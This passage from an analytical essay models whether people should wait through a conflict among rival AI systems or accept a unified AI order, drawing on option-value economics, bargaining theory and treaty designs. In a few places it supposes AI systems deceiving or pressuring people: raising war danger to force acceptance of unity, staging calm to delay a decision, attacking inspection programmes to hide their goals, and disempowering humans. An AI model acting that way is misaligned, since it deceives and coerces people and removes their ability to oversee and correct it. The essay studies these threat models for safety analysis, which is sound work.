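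Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would share few focal points, because an AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Two AIs would share many, and would most easily agree on limits that protect AIs. They might well agree to leave each other's data centres alone, which would help the people living nearby. But neither would need the other to promise not to use a plague, since a plague would hurt neither of them.

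Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that neither aligning the AI systems on both sides nor making them more capable is enough to prevent disaster. He compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments shared a basic human value, since both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, but they nearly fought one anyway. Torges thinks that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have been safe either.

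His reason is that many different settlements may be better than war for both sides, and rationality alone does not determine which one they should choose. Suppose that one AI considers a fair split to be the one with the largest total benefit, while another insists on equal shares. The first makes a final offer of 45 per cent. The second would get only 40 per cent from a war, but they fight because it has committed itself to refusing unfair offers, since an AI known to accept anything would attract worse and worse ones. An AI could acquire such a commitment without its developers intending it, either by copying people who behave that way or because the behaviour was rewarded in training.

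The two AIs might also start with different assumptions about how often threats are bluffs. If one means its threat and the other doubts it, the conflict escalates. They can't easily settle this by agreeing on better assumptions, because any choice will favour one of them and they would have to bargain over that too.

Torges expects these mismatches to be more common among AIs that rival developers train separately. He cites human evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that average offers usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent of the money among students at Western universities, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. Upbringing evidently affects what people consider a reasonable offer. In most experiments that pair players from different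 cultures, the players cooperate less, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because they may simply have distrusted strangers.

### Would capable systems settle cheaply?

The case for expecting little fighting is fairly strong. Most conflicts of interest never become violent, and AIs that could forecast a war accurately could divide what was in dispute according to the expected outcome, without fighting. If they could inspect each other's code or build a joint successor, they could also make promises in ways that no human government has been able to. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can cope with a gradual shift in power by adjusting their bargain as it happens. Torges allows that sufficiently reasonable AIs might work out a fair rule together, though he sees no guarantee that training would produce such AIs.

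This seems right about mature systems that have had time to study one another, but it is less convincing about the first few months. An AI might learn to attack a data centre well before anyone could verify another AI's promises, and abilities would also be changing fastest then. The danger may therefore be concentrated in this early period, when people would have had the least time to learn.

A settlement in which an AI concedes little could also be bad for people. In the bargaining model, suppose an AI is certain to win a war against humanity, so *w* is 1. It will then insist on at least 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share it would lose by fighting, which leaves people with at most *d*. If it would lose only 1 per cent of the pot by defeating them, they could bargain for at most 1 per cent, and they might need much more than that to feed themselves.

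A settlement also ends the conflict, by creating either a unified order or a lasting division. Someone who dismisses the danger of war because AIs would settle quickly can't also rely on a long conflict to give humanity time to choose.

### The record of human wars

Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, measuring their size by battle deaths. A new war began about every two years on average. The sizes of wars with more than roughly 7,000 battle deaths fitted a power law, in which very large events are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. His estimate implies that a death toll ten times as high is reached about 30 per cent as often.

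Clauset then simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed. Long stretches with few large wars, like the one since 1945, were fairly common. He calculated that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. The record is too short to rule out a constant risk, but that doesn't show that the risk has stayed the same.

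Near-misses are another kind of evidence. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, uses documents, testimony and interviews to describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), by Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett, uses a looser standard and lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Neither count gives a probability of nuclear war, because nobody knows how close each incident came to causing one.

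We can learn only a little about the risk of nuclear war from the fact that none has happened since 1945. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since Nagasaki without one would be about 19 per cent, so the record doesn't rule out that rate. At 5 per cent a year the chance would be under 2 per cent, so the record is fairly strong evidence against a rate that high. It is weaker evidence about wars that would kill everyone, because no one would survive such a war to observe the record.

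None of this transfers well to AI systems. Clauset's figures are for battle deaths in wars that people fought, paid for and eventually grew tired of. Even the Second World War killed only about 3 per cent of the world's population, so estimating the rate of wars that end humanity's prospects means extrapolating far beyond the data. The near-misses are a poor guide because people such as Petrov hesitated, whereas an AI might judge a false alarm better than he did or might retaliate within a second. Distance has also tended to keep human enemies apart, because an army weakens as it moves further from home, and Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AIs. The human record does make it hard to believe that the yearly risk of war is zero among powerful rivals who have every reason to avoid it, but it doesn't show whether the risk among AIs would be ten times higher or ten times lower.

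### How risk accumulates

The destruction rate, *h*, is the yearly chance that war ends humanity's ability to have any good future while people are postponing their choice. If *h* stays the same, the chance of avoiding disaster for *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. A rate of 2 per cent, which is an illustration and not an estimate, adds up to a risk of 18 per cent over ten years and 64 per cent over fifty. After 13 years of conflict, the risk would reach the 23 per cent that earlier cancelled the gain from waiting.

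These totals depend heavily on whether the rate changes. In the following illustrations, the rate is always 2 per cent in the first year.

| How the yearly rate changes | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Risk if the conflict never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth of itself each year | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Rises by 3% of itself each year | 21% | 90% | 100% |

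If the yearly risk of disaster falls by a tenth each year, the risks add up to a finite total, and nearly all of the danger comes in the first few decades. If the risk levels off above zero, however low, disaster is eventually certain. Someone who defends a long conflict therefore has to explain what would keep lowering the risk.

The rate could fall because rivals learn, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis. Defences might also improve faster than weapons. But the rate could equally fall because one AI was about to win or because the division had become permanent, and in either case the choice would be disappearing for other reasons.

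Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the long-run risk. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 0 or 4 per cent, still averaging 2 per cent. The risk over fifty years is then about 44 per cent instead of 64, because there is an even chance that *h* is zero. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) describes the same mathematics for discount rates. If the right rate is equally likely to be 0 or 10 per cent, $100 in a hundred years is worth about $50 today, which implies a single rate of 0.7 per cent rather than the average of 5.

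This isn't very reassuring. Over ten years the risk falls only from 18 per cent to 17, and people can't find out which world they are in without living through the years in which the dangerous one might kill them.

### When acting and waiting are both irreversible

In Arrow and Fisher's example of whether to build on a wilderness, only building was irreversible, so the prospect of learning more could only favour waiting. In climate policy, acting and waiting are both hard to undo, because a government can't recover what it spends on cleaner power plants, and greenhouse gases build up while it waits. Kolstad (1996) analysed these two opposing effects in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

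Pindyck explains why the two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on the decision to cut emissions. A government that waits can carry on as before if warming turns out to do little harm, but if the harm is serious, it is stuck with the gas already emitted. That risk is a reason to cut emissions early. A government that has already built new plants will need them if the harm is serious, but it may find that the harm is slight and the plants were unnecessary, which is a reason to hold back.

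In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out sufficient conditions for determining whether the prospect of learning favours doing more or less of something today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies none of them. They then added learning to an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, a government that expected better information should cut emissions less today than one that expected none, and so do more irreversible damage to the climate. But Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argue that the older result, that expecting to learn favours avoiding irreversible damage, holds more widely than economists generally recognize.

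According to Pindyck, the balance in Kolstad's two-period model depends partly on how quickly the gases decay compared with how quickly the equipment wears out. The running illustration involves a similar comparison. Let *s* be the chance that war destroys everything of value before people can use what they learn, and let *e*, as before, be the chance that they can escape an intolerable unified order. Learning then adds 0.15 × (1 − *s*) to the value of waiting and 0.15 × *e* to the value of accepting unity now, because people who find they have accepted a bad order may still be able to leave. Learning therefore favours waiting only if 1 − *s* is greater than *e*. With *s* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.7, it favours accepting unity, by 0.105 to 0.09.

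A 70 per cent chance that people can leave the order may be too much to expect from a misaligned AI. But even if *e* is zero and learning clearly favours waiting, waiting is the worse choice once *s* exceeds the earlier threshold of about 23 per cent.

Climate economists have more often found that the cost of acting is the larger irreversibility. Their reasoning assumes that a short delay does little harm, so it doesn't justify letting the AIs fight on in a war where a single week could be the last. In one of Kolstad's models, with twenty ten-year periods, the cost of acting was the only irreversibility that mattered, because temperatures rise slowly enough that a government can always cut emissions a little more later. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, agrees that the economic side is often the larger. Pindyck reaches a similar result in his own models,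 because adopting a policy commits society to a long and expensive course, whereas a short delay adds only a short period's emissions.

Models with sudden catastrophes are a better match for war. Pindyck describes one by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which a disaster may strike at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. If the yearly chance of disaster is the same however much people pollute, they should pollute more than they would without that risk, since restraint wouldn't make the disaster less likely. If the chance rises steeply enough with pollution, they should pollute less. For AI, the equivalent question is how much of the danger comes from the conflict itself. The risk that a third party releases an engineered plague is no reason to hurry into unity if it is the same under any regime. Only risk that unity would remove counts against waiting, and a unified order that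 was itself likely to kill people might remove very little.

The course people choose can also affect what they learn. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) argues that even people who doubt that humans cause warming have a reason to cut emissions, because the cut would produce evidence about the cause. It adds that raising emissions would also produce evidence, but would do damage they couldn't reverse. A truce between AI systems might likewise show whether they keep promises they would gain by breaking. More fighting could also provide some evidence of this, but people would risk losing all the choices they hoped to make.

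## Putting the estimates together

A simple model can weigh the chance of learning about a unified order against the risk that war or one side's victory comes first. Nobody has measured any of its inputs, and its numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

### A rule for when to wait

The model needs these quantities, with a tolerable unified order worth 1 and a ruined future worth 0:

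- *M* is the value of the best choice people could make today. It is the larger of *p*, the value of accepting unity now, and *r*, the value of lasting division.
- *Q* is the quasi-option value of learning which kind of order they face.
- *a* is the usable learning rate, the yearly rate at which decisive information arrives while people can still act on it.
- *h* is the yearly destruction rate, as before.
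- *u* is the yearly rate at which one side wins, and *q* is what its victory leaves humanity.
- *c* is the yearly cost of waiting, such as war damage that people survive.

The wait ends when usable information arrives, war destroys everything, or one side wins. If these events occur independently and at constant rates, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all three rates. *Exponential Distribution and Poisson Processes*, a summary of university lectures by Sheldon Jacobson, includes this standard theorem.

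| What ends the wait | Chance that it comes first | Value to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information arrives | *a* / (*a* + *h* + *u*) | *M* + *Q* |
| War destroys everything | *h* / (*a* + *h* + *u*) | 0 |
| One side wins | *u* / (*a* + *h* + *u*) | *q* |

The wait lasts 1/(*a* + *h* + *u*) years on average and costs *c* for each of them. If nobody discounts the future, waiting is therefore worth

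(*a* × (*M* + *Q*) + *u* × *q* − *c*) / (*a* + *h* + *u*).

People should wait if this is greater than *M*. Multiplying both sides by *a* + *h* + *u* and then subtracting *a* × *M* from each gives the rule:

**Wait only if *a* × *Q* > *h* × *M* + *u* × (*M* − *q*) + *c*.**

The left side is what people can expect to gain from learning during a year of waiting. On the right, they would lose *M*, the whole value of the choice they could have made today, if there were a war, but only the difference between *M* and the value of what the victor leaves them if there were a victory.

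Because the rates are constant, if people have waited five years and none of the three events has happened, they face the same decision they faced at the start.

The risk of war is easy to count twice. The value of lasting division, *r*, already includes any wars that might follow once the AI systems have settled into it, while *h* covers only the years before people choose. Suppose a peaceful division would be worth 0.6 but has an even chance of ending in a ruinous war. Then *r* is 0.3, and halving it again to allow for war makes learning look half as valuable as it is. The opposite mistake is to set *h* at zero because *r* "includes the risk of war", when *r* leaves out the harm from fighting before the choice.

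### Some cases

The running illustration has *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, so *M* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.15. An *a* of 0.1 means usable information would take ten years to arrive on average if nothing else happened first. The expected gain from learning is then 0.015 a year. With no cost and no chance of victory, waiting is better only if *h* × 0.5 is less than 0.015, so *h* must be below 3 per cent a year.

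With *h* at 3 per cent and *a* at 10 per cent, the chance that war comes first is 3/13, or about 23 per cent, which matches the earlier break-even chance.

| What changes from the baseline | Waiting is better only if *h* is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% a year |
| One side may win (*u* = 0.05, *q* = 0.4) | 2% a year |
| One side will probably win soon (*u* = 0.2, *q* = 0.4) | No level: waiting loses even at zero |
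| Lasting division is worth less (*r* = 0.1) | 1% a year |
| The information is right only 90% of the time | 2% a year |
| People could escape half of all bad orders | About 1.3% a year |

In the third row, the chance that one side wins before people learn anything useful is twice the chance that they learn something first. Even if war could never destroy humanity, waiting would be worth only 0.48, compared with 0.50 for accepting unity at once. A fast-moving contest can therefore make waiting the worse choice even if nobody dies.

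In the fourth row, the limit falls because a poorer alternative to unity makes learning worth less.

If there is no victory and no cost, only the ratio of the yearly risk, *h*, to the yearly rate at which information arrives, *a*, matters. In the baseline, *h* must be less than three-tenths of *a*. If information took a hundred years to arrive instead of ten, people could tolerate only a 0.3 per cent yearly risk.

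*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example to 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent a year. If war between AI systems were that dangerous, waiting would be right in the baseline only if usable information arrived within about two and a half years on average.

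The chance of victory does not affect the rule when *q* equals *M*, because a victor would then leave people with something as good as their best present choice. In the baseline, if *q* is 0.5, the limit on *h* is 3 per cent however likely a victory is. A higher chance of victory still lowers the value of waiting. With *h* at zero and *u* at 0.2, waiting is worth 0.55, compared with 0.65 if nobody could win.

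If *q* were greater than *M*, a quick victory would count in favour of waiting. Anyone who assumes this would have to explain why a conqueror would treat people better than an AI that had to win their agreement. The opposite seems more likely, since people who still have some leverage can ask for terms.

The rule can include other ways of losing the choice. An event with a yearly rate *k* that leaves humanity an outcome worth *v* adds *k* × (*M* − *v*) to the right side. If the danger is that division becomes permanent before people can use what they learn, *v* is 0.3. With no risk from war, waiting would then remain better until *k* reached 7.5 per cent a year. If people survive but lose all influence over the AI systems, *v* depends on what the systems then choose to give them, and could be very low.

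### When unity is simply a bad prospect

Suppose *p* is only 0.1 and *r* is still 0.3. Lasting division is then the best present choice, so *M* is 0.3. *Q* is 0.07. With *a* at 0.1 and no chance of victory, waiting is better than settling for division only if *h* is below about 2.3 per cent.

Someone who compares waiting only with unity will reach a very different limit. Waiting is worth 0.037 / (0.1 + *h*), which is more than the 0.10 from unity until *h* reaches 27 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, for instance, waiting is worth about 0.19. But she could get 0.30 by settling for lasting division today, so this comparison doesn't show that keeping her options open justifies living with a very dangerous war. As in the earlier version of this case, the limit is high mainly because of her low opinion of unity, not because of option value.

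Perhaps nobody can arrange a lasting division yet, because the AI systems won't keep a truce. People might then be right to put up with the conflict until a lasting division is possible, but not because of anything they expected to learn in the meantime.

### Working with unknown rates

Analysts of ordinary public projects also have to use forecasts that may be wrong. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) explains how British officials test an imaginary project called Option Willow. On the central forecast, its benefits exceed its costs by £582,000. The surplus falls to £507,000 if equipment costs 20 per cent more than expected, and to £432,000 if it costs 40 per cent more.

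The officials can also work backwards to a "switching value", the figure at which the project stops being worthwhile. Willow needs an initial investment of £2 million and would break even if that rose to £2,582,000. An analyst may not know what the investment will cost but still be fairly sure it won't overrun by 29 per cent.

The same method works for AI conflict. In the following example, waiting is slightly better than accepting unity under the starting guesses. Each row changes one guess and keeps the others fixed.

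| Quantity | Starting guess | Accepting unity becomes better if it | Evidence that could move the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that unity is tolerable (*p*) | 0.50 | rises above 0.56 | Whether AIs kept their word after gaining control over something important |
| Value of lasting division (*r*) | 0.30 | falls below 0.20 | How much land, energy and computing power people hold, and whether earlier truces lasted |
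| Usable learning rate (*a*) | 10% a year | falls below 6.7% | Whether tests of AI goals have predicted later behaviour, and how quickly governments act on findings |
| Destruction rate (*h*) | 1% a year | rises above 2% | Near-misses, and which weapons AIs can fire without approval |
| Rate of victory (*u*) | 5% a year | rises above 10% | The gap between the strongest AI and its rivals, and whether attack is getting easier |
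| Value of a victory (*q*) | 0.40 | falls below 0.30 | How the likely winner treats people already under its control |
| Yearly cost (*c*) | 0 | rises above 0.005 | Deaths and damage in the conflict so far |

The chance that unity is tolerable needs to change by only 0.06, whereas the destruction rate has to double. But *h* is not the safer guess, because a careful person could easily be wrong about it by a factor of ten, and a margin of two gives little protection against that. Smaller errors can also combine to change the result. If *h* is 1.5 per cent and *a* is 8 per cent, accepting unity is already better, even though neither has reached its own switching value.

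Using ranges shows how much these errors matter. In the baseline case, with no chance of victory, suppose *a* is between 5 and 20 per cent and *h* is between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Waiting then beats accepting unity by about 0.13 if learning is fast and the danger is low, but loses by about 0.09 if learning is slow and the danger is high. These ranges don't settle the question, so someone who needs an answer should try to narrow them before doing more arithmetic. She could decide without knowing the true rates if every plausible combination favoured the same choice.

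Gan deals with a similar problem in a model of AI regulation. A regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Whether both are possible depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan therefore calculates the lowest productivity at which the regulator could achieve both. In his numerical scenario, productivity must be at least 57 per cent of the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

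People deciding whether to prolong a conflict could ask in the same way for a lower bound on how fast usable information would arrive. If they can't rule out a destruction rate of 2 per cent, they need good evidence that the information would arrive at a rate of at least 6.7 per cent, even with no chance of victory. An optimistic average estimate isn't enough, because the information might never come.

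For example, suppose *h* is 2 per cent, and the methods for studying the AIs' goals are equally likely to work, giving an *a* of 20 per cent, or not to work at all. The average learning rate is then 10 per cent, so waiting looks worthwhile at first. But each year without a result makes it less likely that the methods work. After about three and a half years, the chance that they work has fallen from one-half to one-third, the average rate is down to 6.7 per cent, and people should stop waiting.

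*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds a related pattern in a model of when to launch a superintelligent AI. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching early, while intermediate rates lead to the longest delays. The rate rule gives much the same result. With *h* at 2 per cent and no chance of victory, people should not wait if *a* is below 6.7 per cent. Just above that, the wait would average more than 11 years. If *a* were 50 per cent, it would average about two years.

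### The nearest published models

No published model appears to use option value to compare continuing conflict among AI systems with a unified AI order. The rule above combines standard results about waiting and competing risks, and no one has tested whether it describes this choice.

Gan and Bostrom both weigh the benefits of delay against the danger, but neither asks whether several hostile AIs might be better for humanity than one. Gan does not model rivals directly but represents them by a fixed deadline. Bostrom studies when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today.

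Other work covers parts of the problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns both by waiting and by scaling up a technology that may prove dangerous. They show that limiting how fast the company can scale up gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the company learns. That is encouraging for anyone who can't estimate *a*, but it requires a regulator who can enforce the limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when it would be in countries' own interest to stop developing superintelligence. The players are governments that still control their AIs.

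*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) analyses one AI deciding whether to confront a united humanity. Its treatment of several AIs is limited to a conjecture that some conflict is unavoidable if even one has enough reason to confront people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* compares centralized with decentralized AI, but only by listing advantages and disadvantages.

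There are also real-options models of AI, but they concern business decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines firms choosing whether to adopt AI now, run a trial or wait. It identifies an "AI waiting paradox", in which faster expected progress makes AI more attractive overall but can make full deployment today less attractive, because firms expect a better system later.

Climate economics has the problem closest in structure to this one. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the value of information with the cost of irreversible emissions. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a high risk of sudden damage favour early action.

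### What the model leaves out

**Improvement during the wait.** The rule assumes that waiting reveals what unity would be like without changing it. In practice, researchers might use the time to make the eventual order better. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background danger. Here, the yearly rise in *M* belongs on the left side of the rule. If research raised *p* from 0.50 to 0.51 in a year, the limit on *h* for that year would rise from 3 per cent to about 5. Conflict might equally lower *p*, for instance if the AIs that cared most about people lost first.

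**The value of time.** Discounting at a yearly rate *d* adds *d* × *M* to the right side. HM Treasury uses 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years of ordinary public projects, which in the baseline would make waiting wrong even with no war. That rate was not designed for choices about human survival. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* includes 1 per cent for catastrophic risk in the rate, which could overlap with *h*. Removing it leaves 2.5 per cent, and waiting would then be right only if *h* were below 0.5 per cent.

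Even without discounting, delay may harm people alive now. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population each year. He thinks superintelligence might find ways to extend life enormously. If both a tolerable order and a lasting division would have saved these people, and only the interests of existing people count, the limit on *h* falls from 3 per cent to about 2.25 per cent. People who care mainly about future generations would give this harm much less weight.

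**Partial destruction.** Some wars would destroy much of what people value, but not all of it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes a similar limitation in its model of an AI race, which treats catastrophe as all or nothing. It adds that any mixture of better and worse outcomes can be replaced by some single probability of the extreme outcome without changing the conclusions.

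If wars occur at a rate of 6 per cent a year and each permanently destroys a quarter of the value of every remaining choice, the effect is the same as an *h* of 1.5 per cent. This calculation fails if the damage is uneven. For example, a war that killed the few hundred people best able to study AI goals might barely change the value of unity but reduce *a* almost to zero.

The model assumes that the danger of war, *h*, is the same whether the order on offer would be good or bad. Suppose instead that *h* is 6 per cent when the order would be intolerable and zero when it would be tolerable. The average is still 3 per cent, the break-even rate in the baseline, but waiting is worth 0.59 because war mostly destroys futures that were already poor. If the danger exists only when the order would be tolerable, waiting is worth 0.46, and accepting unity is better.

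Hostile AIs seem more likely to start a ruinous war, which makes the first of these patterns more plausible. But they are also more likely to take away people's power to refuse. In the earlier example where people keep that power in only 10 per cent of the bad cases, *Q* falls to 0.015, and if *h* is the same in every case, the limit drops to 0.3 per cent a year. With both correlations, waiting is worth about 0.51, barely more than accepting unity.

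If the danger is falling, waiting can be right even in a year when it fails the rule. With *h* at 6 per cent in the first year and zero afterwards, people in the baseline would lose 0.03 to the risk of war in that year and gain only 0.015 from learning, but waiting as a whole would be worth about 0.61. If the danger is rising, people can wait for now and stop later. Suppose *h* starts at 2 per cent and is multiplied by 1.03 each year. It will pass the 3 per cent limit after almost 14 years, and people should then accept unity if they have learned nothing decisive.

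Learning may speed up as well. Bostrom suggests that for many settings the best plan is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the actual system to study. Gan also allows that later safety research may be more productive, but adds that a late pause can't undo the danger people faced before it began. In a war among AI systems, people might not be able to choose when to pause.

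The rates in the model are fixed, but AI systems could change them on purpose. If people announced that they would accept unity once *h* passed 3 per cent, an AI that expected to run the unified order could make the war more dangerous until they accepted it. A rival that would lose its power under unity might stage a period of calm to delay their decision.

Research into the AIs' goals could also provoke an attack from an AI with something to hide. In the baseline, raising the learning rate *a* by one percentage point helps people only three-tenths as much as raising the destruction rate *h* by one point hurts them. An inspection programme that raised *a* by 10 points would therefore leave people worse off if it also alarmed the AIs enough to raise *h* by more than 3 points.

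## Arrangements between open conflict and permanent unity

The calculations so far have mostly compared waiting through an open conflict with accepting a unified order that people can't leave. Most people would prefer something milder than either. Leaving out the milder options makes both look better than they should, because permanent unity then seems to be the only way to end a war, and war the only way to avoid permanent unity.

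Comparing only war and permanent unity can lead to choosing either one when a milder arrangement would be better. In the running illustration, the usable learning rate is 10 per cent a year and there is no chance that one side wins. Waiting through a war with a destruction rate of 6 per cent is worth 0.41, less than the 0.50 for permanent unity. But waiting would be worth 0.59 if an armed peace cut the destruction rate to 1 per cent, and a unified order that people had an 80 per cent chance of escaping if it turned out badly would be worth 0.62. If the war's destruction rate were 2 per cent, waiting through it would be worth 0.54, which is more than permanent unity but less than either of the milder arrangements. All of these rates are illustrations.

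| Arrangement | What stays open | What closes | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed peace | The AIs can still unite, divide for good or fight | Little at first, though a long standoff may harden into lasting division | Each side, by threatening to retaliate | One side builds a decisive weapon in secret, or a false alarm starts the war |
| Power-sharing treaty | How each party uses its own share | Who gets which resources | The parties, or an enforcer they build together | A party that could now take everything breaks the treaty |
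| Unified order with an expiry date | People can replace it when the term ends | Most large decisions during the term | The order itself, until the date | Those in charge refuse to leave, or make leaving impossible |
| Unity limited to preventing war | Everything except war and preparing for it | Changing the settlement by force | One enforcer, stronger than any single party | The enforcer counts more and more things as preparation for war |

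### Armed peace

In an armed peace, the AI systems stay separate and able to hurt each other, but they don't fight. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse describes how two rival powers might maintain one. They agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to defeat the other, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works only if each side can see what the other is building, no single violation is decisive, and both sides care enough about the future to pass up a quick gain.

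Suppose each side gets 5 a year from the peace. A side that cheats gets 20 in the first year and 2 a year after that, once its rival retaliates. If it values each year's gains at nine-tenths of the previous year's, keeping the peace is worth 50 and cheating is worth 38. If it values them at eight-tenths, keeping the peace is worth 25 and cheating is worth 28, so it cheats. If cheating would win it everything, say 10 a year forever, it cheats however much it values future gains, because 10 a year is always better than 5.

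Washington and Moscow used satellites and inspections to verify their treaties on nuclear arsenals. They also limited their missile defences, because a side that could survive retaliation would have less reason to keep the peace. Moorhouse suggests that rival AI powers might likewise each want to leave the other able to disable its AI capabilities. His main worry is that the technology one side needs to break away may be easy to build up in secret. A new algorithm is much harder to detect by satellite than a missile silo.

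An armed peace between two AIs would lower both the risk of destruction and the chance of a sudden victory, and researchers could probably learn more than they could in a war. But the AIs' threats against each other would not protect people from either of them. People would want their own means of disabling both systems, and the two AIs, however hostile to each other, would share an interest in getting rid of it.

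### Dividing power before anyone has won

A power-sharing treaty divides future resources while nobody knows who would otherwise get them. Moorhouse's Forethought essay argues that some deals must be made early or not at all because they depend on shared uncertainty, just as a homeowner can insure her house against lightning only before it strikes. By contrast, many people think humanity should put off such binding agreements until it knows more.

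In his example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The expected utility of the contest is

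½ × log(10,000) + ½ × log(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is also the utility of 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Since each would settle for anything above 100, a treaty leaves 9,800 units for them to bargain over.

A side with a probability *p* of winning would settle for anything above 10^(4*p*) units. The surplus therefore shrinks as the odds become more lopsided:

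| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus from a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Now suppose the two sides wait a year and the odds move to 90 to 10 in favour of one of them. More than a third of the surplus is then gone, whichever side is ahead. The leader will no longer accept an equal split once its chance of winning rises above about 92 per cent, and it has no reason to share anything once it is certain to win.

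Moorhouse shows that waiting lowers the expected surplus whatever the starting odds. If both sides are rational, the average of tomorrow's possible odds equals today's odds. The surplus is a concave function of the odds, so by Jensen's inequality any spread around that average lowers the expected surplus. In the earlier examples the function was convex, so the same inequality made learning valuable.

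This is consistent with the result that quasi-option value is never negative, because that result applies to a single decision-maker, who can ignore any news she doesn't want. But a government that has fallen behind can't make its rival ignore the fact. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar effect in 1971: once news is public, people can no longer insure against what it reveals.

Waiting can therefore destroy options as well as preserve them. Suppose that, in the running illustration, people could sign a treaty worth 0.60 to them, but only today. Waiting to learn about unity is worth 0.65 if nothing goes wrong, so they gain only 0.05 by waiting, instead of the 0.15 they would gain if permanent unity were the only alternative. A risk of about 8 per cent that war destroys everything would cancel the smaller gain, while a risk of about 23 per cent would be needed to cancel the larger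 one.

The two sides may still disagree about when to sign a treaty. If they expect to share the surplus in some fixed way, the weaker side wants to sign now and the stronger side has reason to wait. Moorhouse argues that the weaker side can offer the stronger a larger share of today's surplus for signing immediately, which leaves both better off than if they had waited.

### Enforcement and safeguards

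One side gains an incentive to break the treaty when it finds that it could win after all. A power about to dominate the world has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Moorhouse considers several remedies, including balanced growth, as in an armed peace. He is fairly unsure whether any would work, though more hopeful than not.

The parties could agree for a limited time and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But a party that has grown stronger by the review will demand better terms, and if everyone knows the date, the parties may race to gain strength before it. Their agreement could then break down well before it expires.

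Each side could also hand some decisions to an AI that would retaliate automatically if the other side broke the terms, or even damage its own side if its own government did. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles was a cruder version. Such an AI makes promises more believable only if the other side can check what it would do, so the problem of verification remains.

The United States and China could jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled military force to enforce a treaty between them. Human governments have never created an impartial world police force, because one strong enough to do its job would be the greatest prize for anyone who could capture it. Moorhouse thinks an AI designed by both sides might be easier to verify and harder to corrupt. The two countries could also merge functions until they depended on each other, as members of the European Union did with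 trade and, in many cases, currency.

His other main concern is that people may give up things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had never owned shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes.

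Moorhouse suggests several safeguards. Anyone making a deal might first have to show that they understand it. A court, or a later AI that both sides chose in advance, could cancel a deal that was foolish on the evidence available when the parties signed it, though it would have to distinguish foolishness from bad luck. Society could cap the share of future resources that each person may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, and restrict how owners use the resources they win.

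He doesn't think any of these is foolproof, and he designed most of them for private deals, where a court has authority over both sides. A cap is probably the easiest to apply to a treaty between powers. If governments could sign away no more than a tenth of what lies beyond Earth, even a terrible treaty would leave nine-tenths undecided. But somebody would still have to stop the parties from seizing the rest.

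### A unified order with an expiry date

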